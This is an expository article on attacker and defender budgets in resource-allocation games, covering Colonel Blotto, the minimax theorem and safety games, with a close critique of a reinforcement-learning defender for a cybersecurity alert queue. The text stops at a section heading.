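# Attacker and Defender Budgets: When a Robust Defence Exists in Resource-Allocation Games

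## What it means for a defence to be robust within a budget

A resource-allocation game is a mathematical model of a contest between players who each have a limited supply of resources, such as troops, money, staff hours or computing power. In the security version, a defender allocates resources to protect a set of targets, an attacker allocates resources to break them, and the rules determine the result from both allocations. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes several cases that fit the model, including coast guards who position vessels against traffickers, wildlife agencies that send out rangers against poachers, and operators who defend computer networks. The best-known resource-allocation game, Colonel Blotto, goes back to a 1921 paper by the French mathematician Émile Borel.

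A defence is robust, roughly, if it holds up against every attack within the attacker's budget. A good record against past attacks is weak evidence about the next one, because an attacker who adapts will look for whatever the defence handles worst. A precise definition must specify what counts as holding up, how much each side may spend, and what each side may do and see. A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on each of these choices.

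### A game with two targets

Suppose the defender guards two targets, A and B. The defender has a budget of X indivisible units and the attacker has Y, and in this example X = 2 and Y = 2. Both sides allocate their units in secret and at the same time. A target holds if the defender has put at least as many units on it as the attacker has, and otherwise it falls. The defender's payoff is the number of targets that hold, and the attacker's is the number that fall.

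Leaving a unit unspent never helps either side, which leaves three allocations each and nine outcomes. In targets held, they are:

| Defender's allocation | Attacker: both on A | Attacker: one on each | Attacker: both on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One on each | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both on B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For example, if the defender splits the units and the attacker sends both to A, A falls (one unit against two) and B holds (one against none). Both targets hold only when the defender happens to match the attack exactly. The two payoffs always add to two, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Game theorists call a game zero-sum when the payoffs add to zero, and a game with any other constant total is effectively the same.

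A policy is a rule for what a player does in every situation it can observe, and it may use chance. Neither side observes anything here before choosing, so a policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each allocation. A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opposing policy. Against an attacker who always sends both units to A, the defender's best response is to put both units on A, and both targets hold. But that allocation leaves B open to any attacker who notices. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker-playing programs, warns more generally that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

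Every row of the table contains a 1, so no fixed allocation guarantees more than one target. If the defender instead picks among the three allocations at random, with equal probability, the defender matches any attack a third of the time and holds 4/3 targets on average. No other set of probabilities guarantees a higher average. The attacker's best response to any policy is the attack that matches the defender's least likely allocation, so the guaranteed average is 1 plus the smallest of the three probabilities, which cannot exceed 1/3. Tossing a coin between "both on A" and "both on B" guarantees no more than a fixed allocation does, because the attacker can put one unit on each target and always take one.

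The guaranteed value of the game, also called the max-min value, is 4/3. This is the best expected result the defender can secure whatever the attacker does. The attacker may randomise too, but the defender only needs to check a policy against the three fixed attacks, one per column. The result against a random attack is an average of the results against fixed attacks, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Some fixed allocation is therefore always among the attacker's best responses, a standard fact that *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2019) relies on.

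Exploitability measures how far a policy's result against its best-responding opponent falls short of the guaranteed value. Any fixed allocation in the small game has an exploitability of 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. A policy with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent secures 1.2 targets, so its exploitability is about 0.13. The equal mixture has an exploitability of zero. In large games, the exact calculation is infeasible. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the example of a form of poker with about 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to search for an exact best response.

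### What the minimax theorem settles

The attacker can also randomise equally over the three attacks, and then no defender policy averages more than 4/3. The most that the defender can guarantee is thus exactly the least to which the attacker can hold the defender. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this agreement is general. Write p for the defender's policy, q for the attacker's and u(p, q) for the defender's expected payoff. The minimax theorem is the equation

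max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)].

The defender chooses a policy first on the left side, and the attacker chooses first on the right. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) note in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* that the left side can never be larger than the right, because knowing the opponent's policy is no disadvantage. Under the theorem's conditions, the two sides are equal to the value of the game, so at least one defender policy secures that value against every attacker policy.

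Von Neumann's theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which each side has finitely many moves. This includes games with whole units, so Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, can assume that a value exists. When the resource can be divided without limit, each side has infinitely many moves and the payoff jumps wherever there is a tie, so the equation can fail. In a game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee is 1/3, but the lowest the opponent can hold that player to is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart, in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, point out that this game amounts to a contest over two battlefields in which one player has a head start. The equation does hold for the ordinary divisible game without head starts, but Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto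 Games*, had to prove it directly because the general theorems that earlier authors cited do not always apply.

Real conflicts may not be zero-sum either. The security games in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) generally are not, since an attacker may highly value a target that matters little to the defender. The defender's max-min guarantee still holds in these games, but it is probably pessimistic, because it allows for attacks that would hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker much.

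Nothing in the theorem bears on whether the value is any good. That depends largely on the budgets. Keep the attacker at two units and vary the defender's:

| Defender's budget | Targets certain to hold | Guaranteed average held | Guaranteed chance that both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The minimax theorem applies to all five games, so the defender has an optimal policy in each, but a defender who follows it can still lose. When the defender has one unit, an attacker who plays well takes exactly one target, wherever the defender places the unit. Every policy that spends the unit therefore has an exploitability of zero, yet a defender who needs both targets loses to such an attacker every time.

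People use "robust" in two senses here. They may mean that no attacker can push a policy below the guaranteed value, and under the theorem's conditions such a policy always exists. Or they may mean that the policy meets an outside standard, such as keeping both targets, which the budgets can make impossible. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) drew this distinction for a system that inspects cyber-alerts. The theorem guaranteed that a policy securing the value existed, and the two budgets determined whether that value was acceptable. From here on, a robust defence is a defender policy that meets a stated standard against every attacker policy within a stated budget.

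### Certainty, probability and averages

With two units, the defender can be certain of keeping one target, can keep 4/3 targets on average, and can keep both with probability 1/3. To be certain of keeping both, the defender needs four units, enough to match the attacker's whole budget at each target. Four is the threshold budget for that standard, meaning the smallest budget with which the defender can force the result. By the same reasoning, the threshold with more targets is the attacker's budget times the number of targets.

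The rule for ties can change the budget needed for a robust defence. In Dziubiński's version of the game, a tie counts as neither a win nor a loss, so to be certain of winning everywhere, the defender must put more units on each target than the attacker has in total. Against an attacker with two units, a defender of two targets would need six units, rather than the four that would be enough if the defender won ties.

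A policy that is best for achieving a high average payoff may be poor for achieving a high probability of success, and vice versa. Behnezhad and colleagues give the example of presidential elections in the United States, where a candidate wants the best chance of reaching 270 electoral votes and cares little about the expected number. They describe a guarantee of success with two numbers, u and p, meaning that the policy secures a payoff of at least u with a probability of at least p, whatever the opponent does. In one of their examples, a player with four units faces an opponent with six over battlefields worth 5, 5, 5 and 10. The player loses all ties and wants a total of at least 10. Choosing among four allocations with equal probability guarantees this with a probability of at most 1/4. The guarantee rises to 2/5 if the player puts everything on the largest battlefield with a probability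 of 2/5, and otherwise spreads the units over the three smaller ones in one of three ways, each with a probability of 1/5.

The right standard depends on how much damage a loss would do. An average may be adequate for a defender who faces many small, recoverable losses. If a single breach would be ruinous, the relevant measure is the chance that every target holds, and almost no defender would accept a one-in-three chance of that.

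### Hard and average budgets

Every budget so far has been a hard budget, a limit that every play must stay within. In a randomised policy, every allocation the player might draw must fit within this limit. An average budget has to hold only in expectation, so some plays may exceed it if others fall below it.

If the defender in the small game has an average budget of two units and the attacker has a hard budget of two, the defender can toss a coin, put two units on each target if it lands heads, and spend nothing if it lands tails. This spends four units half the time and none otherwise, for an average of two. The looser budget raises the guaranteed chance of keeping both targets from 1/3 to 1/2, because both hold whenever the coin lands heads. It does not raise the guaranteed average number of targets held, because an attacker who randomises equally over the three attacks can still limit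 the defender to 4/3.

Researchers often prefer average budgets because they make the mathematics far easier. As Paarporn and Marden explain, the total spending across targets no longer has to fit the budget in every draw. But average budgets are less realistic for some defenders. A security team with ten people on shift tonight cannot send out twenty because it sent out none yesterday. An organisation that pays for computing time by the month may be able to shift its spending in roughly that way. A guarantee calculated for an average budget can therefore be stronger than a defender with a hard budget can achieve, as in the coin toss example.

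### What the attacker may do, and who sees what

A claim that a robust defence exists is incomplete unless it specifies a standard, an attacker budget and the moves the attacker is permitted. The permitted moves are the easiest to overlook. In the earlier game with hard budgets of two units each, if the attacker can divide units into halves but the defender cannot, the attacker can put half a unit on A and one and a half on B. This attack takes B if the defender chose "both on A" or "one on each", and takes A if the defender chose "both on B". The defender's guarantee drops from 4/3 to 1, and the chance of keeping both targets from 1/3 to zero, although neither budget has changed. If the defender can also use halves, each side has five allocations, the defender matches the attack a fifth of the time, and the guarantee recovers only to 6/5.

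Shah and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. Their learned policy held until they let the attacker send alerts in multiples of 30 instead of 60. Making the units in the model very small is not always enough either. Bichler and Ghosh construct a game with two battlefields in which, even on arbitrarily fine grids, an exact solution for the grid leaves one player able to gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount between the grid points.

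With the same budgets, the defender can save 1, 4/3 or 2 targets, depending on who moves first and what the other side sees. If the attacker sees the defender's allocation before choosing, randomising doesn't help, and the defender with two units is back to saving one target. If the defender sees the attack first, it can save both targets by copying the attack.

Seeing an allocation is different from knowing the policy behind it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing that one will play rock is a bad idea, but announcing that one will choose each move with probability one third does no harm. In any two-player zero-sum game with a value, a player who uses an optimal policy loses nothing by publishing it, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret until the opponent has moved. The defender of the two targets could announce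 the equal mixture to the attacker in advance and still average at least 4/3.

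## A worked case: a learned defender of a cyber-alert queue

The defender of two targets spends its whole budget in a single move, but many real defenders spend theirs over days or weeks and must decide each hour whether to act now or save resources for later. In 2018, Shah and colleagues studied such a defender, a program that decides when a cybersecurity team should call in extra staff. It had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives numerical rewards for good results. The researchers trained a second program to attack it, proved a theorem about the two budgets, and concluded that "the player with a resource advantage wins the game". A revised version, published in a journal in 2020, reached the same conclusion. The theorem supports a narrower claim, and in one of the experiments the defender lost to an attacker whose budget was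 no larger than its own.

### The queue and the two budgets

A security operations centre is a team that checks alerts from software monitoring an organisation's network. Almost all of these alerts are false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Overloaded analysts start to skim alerts or suppress whole classes of them, and a skilled intruder can then go unnoticed. An attacker can therefore gain by flooding the team with meaningless alerts.

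In Shah and colleagues' model, ordinary alerts arrive at random at an average rate of 1,919 an hour. Ten analysts, who need 15 seconds per alert and spend 80 percent of their time on this work, can inspect 1,920 an hour. That leaves one spare inspection an hour, while arrivals typically vary by about 44 from hour to hour. A queue therefore builds up even when nobody is attacking, and Shah and colleagues give the normal backlog as 1,175 alerts.

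The game lasts 336 hours, or two weeks. The defender has a hard budget of X = 28,800 extra inspections, which is 120 hours of analyst time. It can use at most 2,400 of them in any hour, and only in chunks of 60, because an extra analyst must work for at least 15 minutes. The attacker has a hard budget of Y extra alerts. One extra inspection removes one alert.

The cost of an hour depends on the backlog b. It is 0 up to 1,175 alerts and 1 from 4,350 alerts upwards, and in between it rises in a straight line:

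f(b) = (b − 1,175) / 3,175.

The researchers equate the two ends of this line with average waits of one and four hours, and the centre they studied considers anything over four hours unacceptable. The defender's payoff for the whole game is minus its loss in the worst hour. The payoff therefore lies between 0 and −1, and one very bad hour lowers it as much as two weeks of equally bad hours.

The attacker sees everything, including how many inspections the defender has left. The defender sees the backlog but not the attacker's remaining budget. A version of the minimax theorem applies, so the game has a value that depends on X and Y.

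### What a large surplus does

Theorem 1 in the 2018 version states that if Y exceeds X by more than 4,800, no defender policy can guarantee an expected payoff better than −0.95. The proof describes an attack that works against any defender. The attacker sends 2,400 extra alerts an hour, the most the game allows, for the first 14 hours. The arithmetic, for a queue that starts empty, is as follows:

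| Quantity | Calculation | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts from the attacker | 14 × 2,400 | 33,600 |
| Ordinary alerts, in all but 0.2 percent of cases at least | 13.7 × 1,919 | 26,290 |
| Ordinary inspections | 14 × 1,920 | 26,880 |
| Ordinary inspections left over for the attacker's alerts, at most | 26,880 − 26,290 | 590 |
| Backlog if the defender has spent everything | 33,600 − 28,800 − 590 | 4,210 |

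A backlog of 4,210 alerts gives a loss of 0.956, and multiplying by the probability of 0.998 gives the −0.95 in the theorem. The arithmetic is correct. The 4,210 is slightly below the four-hour limit of 4,350, but it allows for an unusually quiet 14 hours. The attack leaves 4,786 alerts on average, and the backlog exceeds the limit more than 99 percent of the time.

The surplus of 4,800 is arbitrary. It equals two hours of attack at the maximum rate, beyond the 12 hours that the defender's budget can cancel. If the queue starts at its normal length of 1,175, a surplus of about 3,200 is enough to reach the limit on average.

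### Why a matching defender cannot run out first

When Y is no larger than X, the theorem gives the defender a guarantee through a simple policy. The defender picks a threshold B and, whenever the backlog exceeds it, uses exactly enough extra inspections to bring the backlog back to B.

Suppose B is 1,500 and the queue stands at 1,000 when the attacker sends 800 alerts. The backlog rises to 1,800, and the defender makes 300 inspections to bring it down to 1,500. Later, a busy spell of ordinary traffic adds 200 alerts, and the defender makes another 200 inspections, for a total of 500 against the attacker's 800 alerts. Had ordinary traffic added 500 alerts, the defender would have made 800 inspections in total, equal to the number of alerts the attacker sent.

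The proof that the defender never uses more budget than the attacker compares the real queue with an undisturbed one, which receives the same ordinary alerts but no attack and no extra inspections. Suppose the undisturbed queue stays at or below B throughout the two weeks. The matching rule never cuts the real queue below B, so the real queue is never shorter than the undisturbed one. Each alert from the attacker widens the gap between the two queues by at most one, and each extra inspection narrows it by one. Since the gap never falls below zero, the extra inspections never outnumber the attacker's alerts. A defender with at least the attacker's budget therefore cannot run out first, whatever the attacker's timing.

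This argument works without the defender predicting anything, but it requires an exchange ratio of one. The exchange ratio is how much the defender must spend to cancel one unit of attacker spending, and here one inspection cancels one alert. The argument also requires the undisturbed queue to stay below B. That depends on chance, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

### Checking the size of the guarantee

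The theorem puts the defender's expected payoff under the matching rule at no less than

(1 + f(B)) × (1 − 1/B)^(Nμ/B) − 1,

where N is the number of hours and μ the number of ordinary inspections per hour. The middle factor is meant to be the probability that the undisturbed queue stays below B. For B = 1,500 it is about 0.75.

The sign in the first factor is wrong. The queue stays below B with probability p, in which case the loss in the worst hour is at most f(B). Otherwise the loss is at most 1, so the expected payoff is at least −p × f(B) − (1 − p), which equals (1 − f(B)) × p − 1. For B = 1,500, f(B) is about 0.10, and the printed formula gives −0.17 while the corrected one gives −0.33. Shah and colleagues state a payoff of "around −0.3", so they evidently calculated with the right sign and printed the wrong one. The journal version has the same error. It doesn't affect the argument,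 but anyone who uses the printed formula will overestimate the guarantee.

The probability of 0.75 has a more serious problem. The proof divides the two weeks into busy cycles, each of which begins when an alert arrives at an empty queue and ends when the queue is next empty. It correctly states that the chance of the queue growing beyond B in any one cycle is at most 1/B. *Asymptotic Behavior of the Moments of the Maximum Queue Length* (Eschenfeldt, Gross and Pippenger, 2011) derives a similar result for a queue with random inspection times by treating the queue as a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays until he is ruined or reaches a target. If the game is fair or unfavourable to him, he reaches B dollars with probability at most 1/B. The same reasoning works with fixed inspection times.

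The proof then uses the fact that the queue can't reach B in a cycle shorter than B/μ hours, which is 47 minutes for B = 1,500. At most 430 longer cycles fit into two weeks, and the proof bounds the total risk by taking 1 in 1,500 as the chance that the queue reaches B in each and multiplying. This bound doesn't follow, because 1 in 1,500 is a bound for a cycle drawn from all cycles, and about half of those contain only one or two alerts. A formula in *The Missing Piece Syndrome in Peer-to-Peer Communication* (2010) gives a mean busy period of one hour for this queue, with a standard deviation of about 44 hours. Only about 2 percent of cycles last 47 minutes or more. These include every cycle in which the queue reaches B, so the chance of reaching B in a long cycle is nearer 1 in 75.

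The conclusion may still be true, depending on where the queue starts. If hourly changes in the backlog are treated as steps of a random walk, a queue that starts empty has about a 94 percent chance of staying below 1,500 for a fortnight, which is better than the 75 percent in the theorem. But a working centre seldom starts with an empty queue. From the normal backlog of 1,175, ordinary traffic alone takes the queue past 1,500 in more than half of all fortnights. A matching defender would then use inspections on ordinary alerts, and an attacker with an equal budget could outlast it. A higher threshold reduces this risk but lengthens waits. Shah and colleagues set B to 2,233 in their experiments, and ordinary traffic takes the queue past that threshold in roughly one fortnight in ten.

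### Between a small surplus and a large one

Shah and colleagues concluded that a robust policy exists only when the attacker has the lower budget. This goes beyond their theorem. The guarantee for the matching rule also holds when budgets are equal, and the 2018 version does not cover an attacker whose surplus is between 0 and 4,800 alerts, or up to a sixth of the defender's budget.

The journal version narrows the gap by restating the 14-hour attack for a surplus of any size. With a surplus of 10 percent, or 2,880 alerts, the new formula puts the defender's expected cost at 0.39 or more, approximately, whatever the defender does. This minimum corresponds to an average wait of a little over two hours, which is worse than the ideal but well within the centre's limit. For a surplus below roughly 1,200 alerts, the formula gives a minimum cost of zero, so it doesn't limit how well a defender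 could do.

The matching argument also bounds the backlog when the attacker has R more alerts than the defender has inspections. While the defender still has budget, the backlog stays at or below B. Once the budget is gone, the gap between the real and the undisturbed queue is at most R, so the backlog never exceeds B + R. With B = 1,500 and a surplus of 1,000, the backlog never exceeds 2,500, or about two and a quarter hours of waiting. With B = 1,450, even the 10 percent surplus leaves the backlog at 4,330 or less, just inside the limit.

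Both results depend on the undisturbed queue staying below B, as the original guarantee does. This is very likely for a queue that starts empty, and the defender then has a policy that meets the four-hour standard with high probability against every attacker policy, even if the attacker's budget is somewhat larger than the defender's. The claim that robustness exists "only when" the attacker has the smaller budget is therefore false for the centre's own standard. The defender's budget can be smaller by roughly the number of alerts that the defender can tolerate in the queue. The theorem does establish that this slack is limited. It is a few thousand alerts and doesn't grow with the budgets, so in a contest over millions of alerts the two budgets would have to be nearly equal.

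### The experiments

The experiments used the learned policy as the defender, not the matching rule. That policy had been trained on random surges of alerts, without an adaptive attacker. Shah and colleagues froze this policy and trained an attacker against it, again by reinforcement learning. They simulated each pairing 500 times and counted the hours in which the average wait fell into each of four bands. The simulations also included absent analysts and other disruptions, which the theorem leaves out.

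| Defender | Attacker's budget | Limit on attacker | Result over 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Equal | 2,057 alerts a day | Wait never above two hours |
| Learned policy | Equal | No daily limit | Wait never above three hours, and at most two in 97 percent of hours |
| Learned policy | 10 percent larger | 2,262 alerts a day | Wait above four hours in 22 percent of hours |
| Two fixed rules | Equal | No daily limit | Wait between three and four hours at worst |

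The two fixed rules in the last row are the matching rule with B = 2,233 and a more aggressive variant that cuts the backlog to 1,175 whenever it passes 2,233. Both recovered from the attacker's opening barrage but did worse than the learned policy. A rule with a guarantee against every attacker can still get a mediocre result against a particular one. The researchers consider the matching rule a serious candidate for use in practice because people can understand it and are more likely to trust it.

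The 10 percent surplus falls in the range that the 2018 theorem leaves open, so the theorem cannot explain why the defender lost there, but a rough calculation can. Once the defender's budget is gone, 2,880 surplus alerts on top of a normal backlog of 1,175 make 4,055, which is 295 short of the limit. Ordinary traffic over two weeks easily moves the queue up or down by several hundred alerts, so the backlog should pass the limit in some runs but not others, and mostly towards the end. Shah and colleagues report the same pattern. In runs with few ordinary alerts, the defender kept enough in reserve and the wait stayed acceptable.

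The result for equal budgets with no daily limit is weaker evidence than it looks. As the researchers describe it, the trained attacker had no fixed limit on alerts per hour, while the defender could inspect at most 2,400 extra alerts an hour. If an attacker sent 6,750 alerts in a single hour, less than a quarter of its budget, about 4,350 would remain in the queue even after the largest response any defender policy could make. The trained attacker did send its alerts early, over a few hours, but evidently never in such a burst. Its training reward included a bonus for holding alerts in reserve, meant to speed up learning, and the researchers note that this bonus acted as a soft limit on hourly attacks. The defender may have survived because the attacker had learned to hold back too many alerts. The theorem avoids this problem by giving both sides the same hourly cap, which makes that cap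 another condition of the claim that equal budgets are enough.

### How equal budgets became unequal

Up to this point both sides had moved in multiples of 60. The defender had a practical reason, the 15-minute minimum for an extra analyst, but an attacker doesn't have to send alerts in multiples of 60. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker that could send them in multiples of 30. It had the same total budget as the defender and the stricter daily limit, under which the learned policy had never failed. Against this attacker, the wait exceeded four hours in 12 percent of all hours.

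The attacker had found that a few extra alerts could provoke a much larger response. If 30 alerts provoke 60 inspections, 30 of those inspections have no attacking alert to remove. The journal version describes two ways these are wasted. The extra analysts may empty the queue and then have nothing to do, or they may clear ordinary alerts that the regular analysts would have reached later, leaving the regular analysts idle when traffic slackens. The centre has only one spare inspection an hour, or 336 in two weeks, so it can hardly ever make up the loss. Towards the end of the fortnight, the defender had run out of inspections, and the attacker used its remaining alerts to build up the queue unopposed.

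A defender who always uses 60 inspections to cancel 30 alerts has an exchange ratio of two. Its 28,800 inspections would cancel only 14,400 of the attacker's alerts, so with a budget equal to the attacker's, it would do as badly as a defender with half that budget and a ratio of one. The actual ratio was probably lower. If it were always two, an attacker using its full daily allowance would exhaust the defender's budget after a week, and the wait would be unacceptable in about a third of all hours, not 12 percent.

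Rounding up puts the defender at a disadvantage, rather than the chunk size of 60 itself. A matching defender could wait until the backlog exceeds B by a full 60 before spending a chunk. The real queue would still never drop below B, so the proof would go through unchanged, though the backlog could be up to 59 alerts above the threshold. The researchers' tests fit this explanation. Against the attacker with chunks of 30, the matching rule performed well, while the aggressive rule ran out of inspections before the end. The aggressive rule keeps the queue shorter, which probably leaves the regular analysts idle more often.

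The successful attack broke the learned policy, which Theorem 1 does not cover. The theorem's guarantee applies to the matching rule. Shah and colleagues present the attack as a warning that an attacker can exploit assumptions in the mathematics in spite of the theorem, which is fair as a general lesson but not as an account of this attack.

### When the exchange ratio is not one

The model measures budgets in alerts and inspections, which makes them look more comparable than they are. The defender's 28,800 inspections take 120 hours of skilled work. The model leaves out the cost of the attacker's 28,800 alerts, which a script that triggers false alarms may produce very cheaply. If both budgets were measured in money, the exchange ratio could be far above one, and a defender with the larger budget could easily lose.

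A defender can sometimes change the ratio in its own favour. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) studies denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker swamps a server with requests. Filtering out bad requests lowers the defender's costs, but even with a filter that stops 99.9 percent of them, the remaining cost doubles whenever the attacker doubles its spending. It proposes a price that rises during an attack. The server charges one unit for the first request, two for the second, and so on, and returns to one unit each time it estimates that a genuine request has arrived. The fee may be computing work or bandwidth.

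Suppose an attacker sends 100 bad requests before a genuine one arrives. The attacker pays 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 units. The genuine client pays 101, and the server spends one unit on each of the 101 requests, so the defending side pays 202 in total. With 1,000 bad requests, the attacker pays 500,500 and the defending side 2,002. The attacker's cost rises about a hundredfold, while the defending side's rises about tenfold. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, when the server can estimate genuine traffic reasonably well, the defending side's cost grows only with the square root of the attacker's spending, for a given amount of genuine traffic. They also prove that no pricing method, even a randomised one, can improve on the square root.

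Computer scientists call defences of this kind resource-competitive. *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (2012) describes their cost with two functions, one for the small fixed cost when nobody attacks and one for the cost that grows with the adversary's spending. Under the matching rule, the second function is a straight line with a slope of at most one, so the larger budget wins once the slack in the queue is used up. If the cost grew only with the square root of the adversary's spending, a much poorer defender could outlast its attacker. An alert centre cannot copy the pricing scheme directly, because its alerts come from its own sensors and nobody pays to submit one. It can only make alerts harder to trigger or reduce the work needed to dismiss them. Automatic screening reduces that work, but it lowers the ratio only by a constant factor, as a filter does.

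### Retraining, and what the later attacks prove

Shah and colleagues repaired the learned policy by retraining it with the successful attacker included in its simulated experience. They borrowed the idea from the double-oracle method, in which each side repeatedly adds a best response to the other's policies. In each round, they trained a defender, froze it, trained an attacker against it, and checked whether the backlog grew too large. If it did, they added the new attacker to the defender's training.

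Against the attacker with chunks of 30, one round of retraining was enough to keep the wait at two hours or less in 95 percent of hours, and between two and three hours in nearly all the rest. The new policy let the backlog grow further than the old one had before it called in extra analysts. This was closer to the matching rule, although the policy's average queue was still shorter than the rule's. The researchers then trained more attackers against the new policy, with various chunk sizes below 30, down to single alerts, but none succeeded.

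The failure of these attacks is evidence that the defence is robust, because the same method of training attackers had found the original weakness and single alerts are the smallest chunks possible. After 500 runs without a failure against a fixed attacker, a standard rule of thumb also gives 95 percent confidence that this attacker would succeed in fewer than 3 runs in 500.

But that figure applies only to the attackers that the researchers trained. A stronger attacker with the same budget may exist, because reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a best response. The original policy had also survived a trained attacker with the same budget, until the researchers changed the chunk size. The later attackers differed from the successful one in chunk size, so their failure doesn't show what would happen with a larger budget or a burst too big for the defender's hourly cap.

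Public accounts have blurred this distinction. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported in *New discovery robustly screens cyberattacks* (2020) that the approach "reveals that there exists a defender's policy" that is robust against any attacker. That result comes from the theory, which covers a simplified centre with no absent staff and gives an explicit guarantee only for the matching rule. The experiments tested a different policy, which performs better against the attackers in the tests but has no guarantee. Six years later, Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 119 publications on alert screening and still listed robustness against adversaries among the field's persistent gaps.

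## Finding the budget threshold when both sides see the moves

In the alert queue, the matching defender's guarantee held only with some probability, because ordinary alerts arrive at random. Other games have no random events, and the players take turns and see each other's moves. If such a game also has finitely many positions, one side can always force the result it wants, and we can calculate which side. Repeating the calculation for different budgets gives the exact threshold. For a few games, a short formula gives the threshold instead.

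### Working backwards from a breach

In one example, a system fails as soon as two of its components are broken at the same time. The attacker moves first, and the two sides alternate. On each turn, the attacker may spend one unit to break a component, and the defender may spend one unit to repair one. Either side may pass. The defender starts with X units and the attacker with Y, and each can see how many the other has left.

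This is a safety game, a turn-based game that the defender wins if play never reaches an unsafe position. A position records everything that affects the rest of the game. Here that means the number of broken components, both remaining budgets and whose turn it is. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, set out the standard method for solving safety games, which starts from the unsafe positions and works backwards:

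1. Begin with the set of unsafe positions.
2. Add every position where it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add every position where it is the defender's turn and all moves lead into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

Each round uses the set as it stood at the end of the round before. In the game with broken components, the first five rounds add these positions:

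| Round | Whose turn | Components broken | Defender's units | Attacker's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Either | 2 | Any | Any |
| 1 | Attacker | 1 | Any | At least 1 |
| 2 | Defender | 1 | 0 | At least 1 |
| 3 | Attacker | 0 | 0 | At least 2 |
| 4 | Defender | 1 | 1 | At least 2 |
| 4 | Defender | 0 | 0 | At least 2 |
| 5 | Attacker | 0 | 1 | At least 3 |

In round 1, one component is already broken and the attacker can break a second. In round 2, the defender doesn't have enough budget for the repair that would prevent this. In round 4, a defender with one broken component has enough budget for the repair, but making it would use up the last unit and lead to a position from round 3.

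The pattern continues in later rounds. From the start of the game, the attacker wins if it has at least two units more than the defender. The defender's threshold budget is therefore Y − 1, for any Y of at least 1. The defender can have one unit fewer than the attacker because it never has to repair the damage done by the attacker's last unit.

The set at the end of the calculation is the attacker's winning region. From a position added in round 5, for example, either the attacker can move to a position added in an earlier round, or every defender move leads to one. The attacker can therefore keep lowering the round number until play reaches an unsafe position. The remaining positions form the defender's winning region. No attacker move from these positions leads into the attacker's region, because step 2 would have added any position with such a move. The defender always has at least one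 move that stays outside the attacker's region, because step 3 would have added any position without one. A defender who keeps choosing such moves stays safe forever.

Every position belongs to either the attacker's region or the defender's, so from every position one player has a policy that beats all the other's policies. Game theorists call such a game determined. As Hsain and Almuhammadi point out, determinacy means that no defence exists if the starting position is in the attacker's region, which is a much stronger statement than that nobody has found one.

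Each position includes a counter that tracks the budget. Hsain and Almuhammadi model an attacker who may knock out machines in a small network at most twice, and their counter records how many of these attacks the attacker has used. The analyst should delete any move that would exceed the attacker's budget. Hsain and Almuhammadi warn against the easy mistake of treating an over-budget position as a rule violation and putting it in the unsafe set with the breaches, because the attacker could then win from anywhere by exceeding the budget.

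The work grows only in proportion to the number of positions and moves, but tracking both budgets multiplies the number of positions. Two budgets of 28,800, as in the alert queue, have more than 800 million combinations, even if a position records nothing else. Large games therefore need a formula or some other shortcut.

### From winning regions to a threshold

Deleting some of the attacker's moves never shrinks the defender's winning region. This seems obvious, but the proof is short and shows exactly what it depends on. Run the backward calculation twice, once with all the attacker's moves and once with some deleted. Both runs start from the same unsafe set. Suppose that after some number of rounds, the set in the restricted game lies inside the set in the full game, and consider a position that the next round adds in the restricted game:

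- If it is the attacker's turn, a permitted move leads into the restricted set. The same move exists in the full game and leads into the full set, so the position belongs there too.
- If it is the defender's turn, all the defender's moves lead into the restricted set, and hence into the full set. The defender has the same moves in both games, so again the position belongs to the full set.

The restricted set therefore stays inside the full one in every round, so the defender's region, which is everything outside, never shrinks.

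An attacker with 10 units can make any sequence of moves that an attacker with 9 can, so a defence that holds against 10 units also holds against 9. Extra units can't hurt the defender, because it can leave them unspent. For a fixed attacker budget, there is therefore a threshold above which the defender can win and below which it can't. Because the game is determined, the attacker can win whenever the defender can't. If the defender loses however much it has, the threshold is infinite.

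The defender's guaranteed chance of success is zero below the threshold and one at or above it. When allocations are hidden, as in the game with two targets, it can instead rise in steps.

The proof fails if the defender also loses moves. A rule that limits both sides, such as a minimum size for every move, may favour either side. In the alert queue, only the attacker gained the option of smaller chunks, so the change could not have helped the defender.

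Simultaneous moves can also leave a game undetermined, with neither player able to force a win. *Reachability Poorman Discrete-Bidding Games* (Avni, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. Neither can guarantee a win, because any fixed choice loses to one of the opponent's.

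### Spencer's game: a threshold from a formula

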